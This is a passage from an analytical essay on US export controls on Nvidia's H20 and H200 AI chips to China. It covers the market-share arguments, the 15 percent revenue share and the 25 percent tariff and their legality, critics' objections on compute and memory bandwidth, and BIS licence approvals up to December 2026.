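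DeepSeek's experience fits this. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that it could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference. 凤凰网 reported that DeepSeek has supported both companies' chips since its V4 model. DeepSeek now depends less on Nvidia than it did, but it does not run only on Huawei's chips, as in Huang's hypothetical.

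The market-share argument is weaker for the H20 in particular, because developers depend on CUDA most in training, where the H20 is weak, and least in inference, where it is strong. Good training chips would tie Chinese laboratories to Nvidia more closely, but Sacks and Lutnick said they did not want to sell China those. The H20 still helps Nvidia somewhat, since engineers like to use the same tools for training and inference, and each H20 gives them a reason to keep using CUDA.

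In his thought experiment, Huang also overlooks that DeepSeek's model is open, so anyone who downloads its parameters can adapt it to other hardware. If the model came out on Huawei's chips first, Nvidia would have a strong incentive to adapt it to its own. Huawei would gain a head start and a reputation, but not control over who runs the model or on which chips.

### Whether sales slow Beijing's drive for its own chips

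The Chinese government started to discourage H20 purchases within weeks of the reversal. After the internet regulator's summons of 31 July, officials urged companies in August to avoid the chip, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that senior officials had turned against the chip partly because they found Lutnick's remarks insulting. CSIS's *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production* discusses Nvidia's sudden halt to H20 production in August and its plans for a Blackwell alternative. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

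Huang said that month that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). That is hard to reconcile with its 55 percent share for the year. He may have meant only current sales of advanced chips, while the annual figure would include all the H20s Nvidia shipped before the ban. The 678,000 chips of early 2026 are harder to explain, unless many were cheaper models.

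Beijing treated the much stronger H200 similarly after Trump approved its sale in December 2025. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences granted case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in a quarter and then stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. When Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, Chinese investors cheered and state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns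 to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

Defenders of the sales can blame the ban for Nvidia's losses in China. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Washington allowed H200 sales. 凤凰网 attributes Nvidia's losses to unreliable supply, saying Washington changed its H20 policy so often that buyers began to prefer a chip they could count on getting to the fastest one. If that is right, the July reversal came too late to repair the damage from the April ban.

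But Huang's figures suggest that Nvidia began losing market share in China much earlier. In May 2025 he said that its share there had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. For most of that time Nvidia was free to sell China weakened chips such as the H800 and the H20, which is roughly the policy Sacks was defending in July. Nobody knows how far its share would have fallen if the United States had sold China nothing. Huang concluded that controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. His evidence supports selling China better chips, or giving up on the market, more than it supports selling deprecated ones.

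### What Huang and Sacks said afterwards

In March 2026 Ben Thompson asked Huang whether he was surprised that the Chinese government was now in his way. Huang said no, because China would naturally want its own technology to develop, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He pointed to Huawei's record year and to five or six Chinese AI chip companies that had gone public. He still wanted American chips in China, because he expected Chinese open models to spread to Europe and Southeast Asia and thought American technology had to be ready for them. The next month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He hasn't explained how the United States can avoid conceding a market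 whose government rejects the chips.

Sacks acknowledged the problem in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. In the interview on Dailymotion, he had answered his critics by saying that the Biden administration approved the H20 in unlimited quantities and that no one minded until Trump agreed to sales. But the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China had asked for controls on the H20 in January 2025, and Sacks himself had defended the ban that April.

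In the same interview, Sacks said he judges the AI race by global market share, and that America will have won if its technology has 80 percent in five years. By that measure, the United States should sell China its best chips, since they would win the most customers. Sacks would not sell them because they would be "too beneficial" to China. He therefore also needs a way to judge how much a chip helps the country that buys it, which market share doesn't measure.

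## August 2025: the 15 percent revenue share and the security objections

On 11 August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 to China. In remarks replayed that week on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*, he told reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 percent and that Huang had negotiated it down. He compared the export ban to a restrictive covenant, a clause in a property deed that limits what the owner may do with the land, and said Nvidia should pay the country to be released from it. He was also open to selling China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent.

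Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, put Chinese demand for the H20 at $10 billion to $15 billion. On sales of that size, the government's share would have been $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion.

All-In released its next episode on 15 August. The show notes from All-In (2025) list five segments, on AI psychosis, America's social fabric, student debt, the police in Washington, and venture capital. The revenue share did not get its own segment, though the hosts may have mentioned it in passing. By contrast, they had spent about 20 minutes on the ban in April.

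### Whether the arrangement was legal

The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports under that clause because the charge depended on the value of the cargo, not on how much the exporter used the port. A share of revenue also depends on value. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's rules, also forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application.

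The government could have argued that H20 shipments to China are not exports from any American state, since TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. It could also have argued that the payments were more like contract payments than a tax, because the companies had agreed to make them. That second argument is weaker against the ban on fees, since the companies agreed only because they needed the licences. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but they wanted to sell the chips.

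Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent was soon presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell to China. Nvidia, however, warned investors that any government request for a percentage of revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

### What became of the money

By late August Nvidia had licences for some Chinese customers but had shipped nothing under them, according to a filing quoted by Capital Brief. Officials had expressed an "expectation" of a 15 percent share of revenue, but the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia (2026) gave much the same account in its quarterly report for the period to April 2026, but described the expectation as "15% or more". There was still no regulation, and its description of the arrangement mentions no payment.

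Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each, so the government's 15 percent would have been $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, and 15 percent of that would be nearly $59 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that AMD was ready to pay.

China's discouragement of H20 purchases explains most of this, and is also why the large sales the critics feared never happened under these licences. But in August 2025 people expected Nvidia to sell a million H20s, and the critics were arguing about sales on that scale.

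### The critics' case

Twenty former officials and policy specialists wrote to Lutnick on 28 July 2025, asking him to ban the H20 again. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 was a strong chip for inference and that inference had driven recent gains in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had made a similar argument to Lutnick ten days earlier.

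Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND and a co-author of the 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, explained the technical case on ChinaTalk. Like Sacks in April, he pointed out that models now do more of their computation while answering, which had made the H20 more useful since its release. This matters for security controls based on computing power because a limit on arithmetic speed does little to restrict how many copies of a stolen or downloaded model a country can run. The objection is weaker if the chips mostly run shopping assistants and customer service, as many inference chips do, but nobody can tell from a sales record how a buyer plans to use them.

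Heim next argued that developers use the text a model generates to train its successor. If so, a regulator who estimates a country's training capacity from arithmetic speed alone will underestimate it, though by how much is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, a developer can generate many answers at once on each chip, which uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity and shrinks the H20's advantage. Longer answers increase that advantage.

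The critics also worried about supply. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale, and they could not sell it separately to China. An H20 carries six units of it and an H100 five, so a million H20s sold to China would contain enough for 1.2 million H100s. The July letter argued that these sales would worsen shortages for American buyers, who compete for the same memory and for TSMC's production lines. This argument applies to the 300,000 H20s Nvidia reportedly ordered that month, but not to those it already had in stock.

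Memory is one of the best targets for export controls that depend on a few suppliers. Heim thought it mattered more than the H20. He said that if he were running China, he would ask for the memory first, because it would improve every chip Huawei made. He wanted Washington to refuse that request even if it allowed H20 sales.

He objected to the revenue share because export controls were supposed to protect national security, which he didn't think was for sale: "It's just money. Money doesn't help you." He would have accepted H20 sales in return for a good enough security concession from China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that putting a price on security concerns signalled to allies and China that American principles were negotiable. Moolenaar objected to setting a precedent that gave the government a reason to grant licences.

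This is the most persuasive of the objections because it holds whether or not the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands. If it is, taking 15 percent of the revenue doesn't make it safer. If it isn't, the government has no security reason to require a licence and so nothing to charge for. Washington also needs the Dutch and South Korean governments to make their own companies give up Chinese sales, and it has less standing to ask while it takes a share of Nvidia's.

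Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said on the same episode that the sales help Nvidia but hurt American AI firms, which then face stronger Chinese competitors. He was puzzled that so few of these firms had complained. Heim thought this was because most depended on Nvidia for chips and did not want to cross Huang. Anthropic, which was moving towards chips from Google and Amazon, had spoken out. Its position also suits its business, since it competes with Chinese developers.

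Heim preferred renting chips to Chinese companies over selling them, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Chinese companies could legally use chips in American-owned data centres at the time. He admitted that he might be worrying too much. If AI turns out not to be decisive in the next four or five years, he said, the H20 sales will have done little harm, since much better chips will have replaced the H20 by then.

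### One million H20s, counted two ways

How many H100s would a million H20s be worth? By arithmetic speed:

1,000,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 150,000

By memory bandwidth:

1,000,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1,190,000

The second answer is eight times the first. Which is more accurate depends on how the buyer uses the chips, above all on how many people each chip serves at once. The table uses the same 70-billion-parameter model as the earlier single-chip comparison and leaves out the memory each conversation needs.

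| Use of the chips | H100s that would match one million H20s |
|---|---|
| Training, where arithmetic is the limit | 150,000 |
| Inference, 295 or more users per chip | 150,000 |
| Inference, 100 users per chip | 440,000 |
| Inference, 44 users per chip | 1,000,000 |
| Inference, 37 or fewer users per chip | 1,190,000 |

Including the conversations would favour the H20. After loading this model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for conversations and the H100 has 10, so a single H100 would run out of memory before reaching the larger numbers of users.

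People who call the H20 obsolete are looking at its arithmetic speed, at the top of the table, while those who say it beats the H100 are looking at its memory bandwidth, at the bottom. Both can have the numbers right and still disagree about whether to sell it, because they disagree about what the export controls are for. Miller said on ChinaTalk that the U.S. should limit arithmetic speed if the goal is to stop China from training the best models, and memory bandwidth if the goal is to limit how much AI China can run. The 2023 rule limited arithmetic speed. The April 2025 ban limited memory bandwidth, but the government dropped that limit in July without announcing that its aim had changed.

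### The replies from the administration and Nvidia

Trump answered that the H20 was an old chip and that Huawei already made something similar. Huawei's Ascend 910C is in fact about five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. Heim replied that the 910C has less memory bandwidth and, more importantly, that Huawei couldn't make many. He compared a million H20s with the 200,000 AI chips that US officials expected from Huawei in 2025.

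That comparison also depends on the measure. If all 200,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would match about 1.05 million H20s in arithmetic speed but only 160,000 in memory bandwidth. Selling China a million H20s would therefore add the equivalent of about one year of Huawei's output in arithmetic speed, or about six years in memory bandwidth. This makes Heim's point about quantity strong for inference but much weaker for training.

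Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and American leadership, and that the American technology stack could become the world's standard if the country competed globally. She was repeating the market-share argument, and didn't address what the buyers would do with the chips. Huang had addressed that question in July, when he told CNN that China's military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. But the same reasoning applies to any Chinese company that plans ahead, which undercuts his claim that sales would keep China dependent.

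Nvidia said in its 2026 report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and that this had helped its competitors build developer and customer bases to challenge it worldwide. It blamed the American and Chinese governments, saying it could not make a competitive product that both would approve.

### The H200 and the 25 percent

On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200. This chip has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1.43 times the H100's. It is strong on both measures, so the argument about which one to use hardly matters.

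The government's share rose to 25 percent, and this time officials used a sounder legal form, an import tariff. The Constitution bans taxes on exports but allows duties on imports. The licence requires an inspection in the United States, so the chips travel there from Taiwan and incur the 25 percent tariff on arrival, before going on to China. Nvidia told investors that it might be unable to pass the cost on to customers.

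In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would consider license applications case by case if the seller showed that the exports would not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The conditions on supply and volume meet two of the critics' complaints about the H20, though they apply to a far better chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

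Pottinger told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had already introduced a bill to give Congress notice of such sales, as it already gets for arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. Sacks publicly opposed the bill. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call (2026).

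### Approvals and pressure on BIS

BIS approved licences faster than the chips were delivered. Figures released by the House committee in November 2026 show that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, four companies that the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In arithmetic speed, the approved chips would equal at least 880,000 H100s, nearly six times the total for a million H20s.

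Nvidia had told investors in its report for the quarter to April that its licences covered "small amounts". That is hard to reconcile with the committee's total, even after subtracting AMD's part. But the approved chips had not necessarily been delivered. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million, compared with $9 million for a 15 percent share of Nvidia's licensed H20 sales.

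Three people told The Information, an American technology publication, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. BIS's response to the committee's figures doesn't settle whether Kessler overruled anyone. The bureau cited its record of openness with Congress about both approvals and rejections, and said the January rule had added security requirements.

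Six anonymous senior sources also told Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that in May, August and November 2026 Trump had approved action against companies suspected of diversion, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted carrying it out. Lutnick reportedly warned that it would start a trade war with China. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted him about the delay and did not immediately comment on the rest. If the accounts are right, the agency in charge of the controls was pushing sales through while holding back enforcement, which is close to what Moolenaar had feared when the government first took a share of the revenue. The accounts don't show that the revenue share was the reason.

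### The position in December 2026

The administration blocked Chinese companies' remote access to the latest American chips in November 2026. On 20 November Bessent said that this was enough and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Chinese companies may now buy H200s with a licence but may not rent the newest chips, which is nearly the reverse of what Heim proposed in 2025.

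Huang defended licensed sales to China in December, telling Congress that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", as transcribed by Hendrix. In late November, BIS still based H200 licences on the January rule, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and did not plan to resume.
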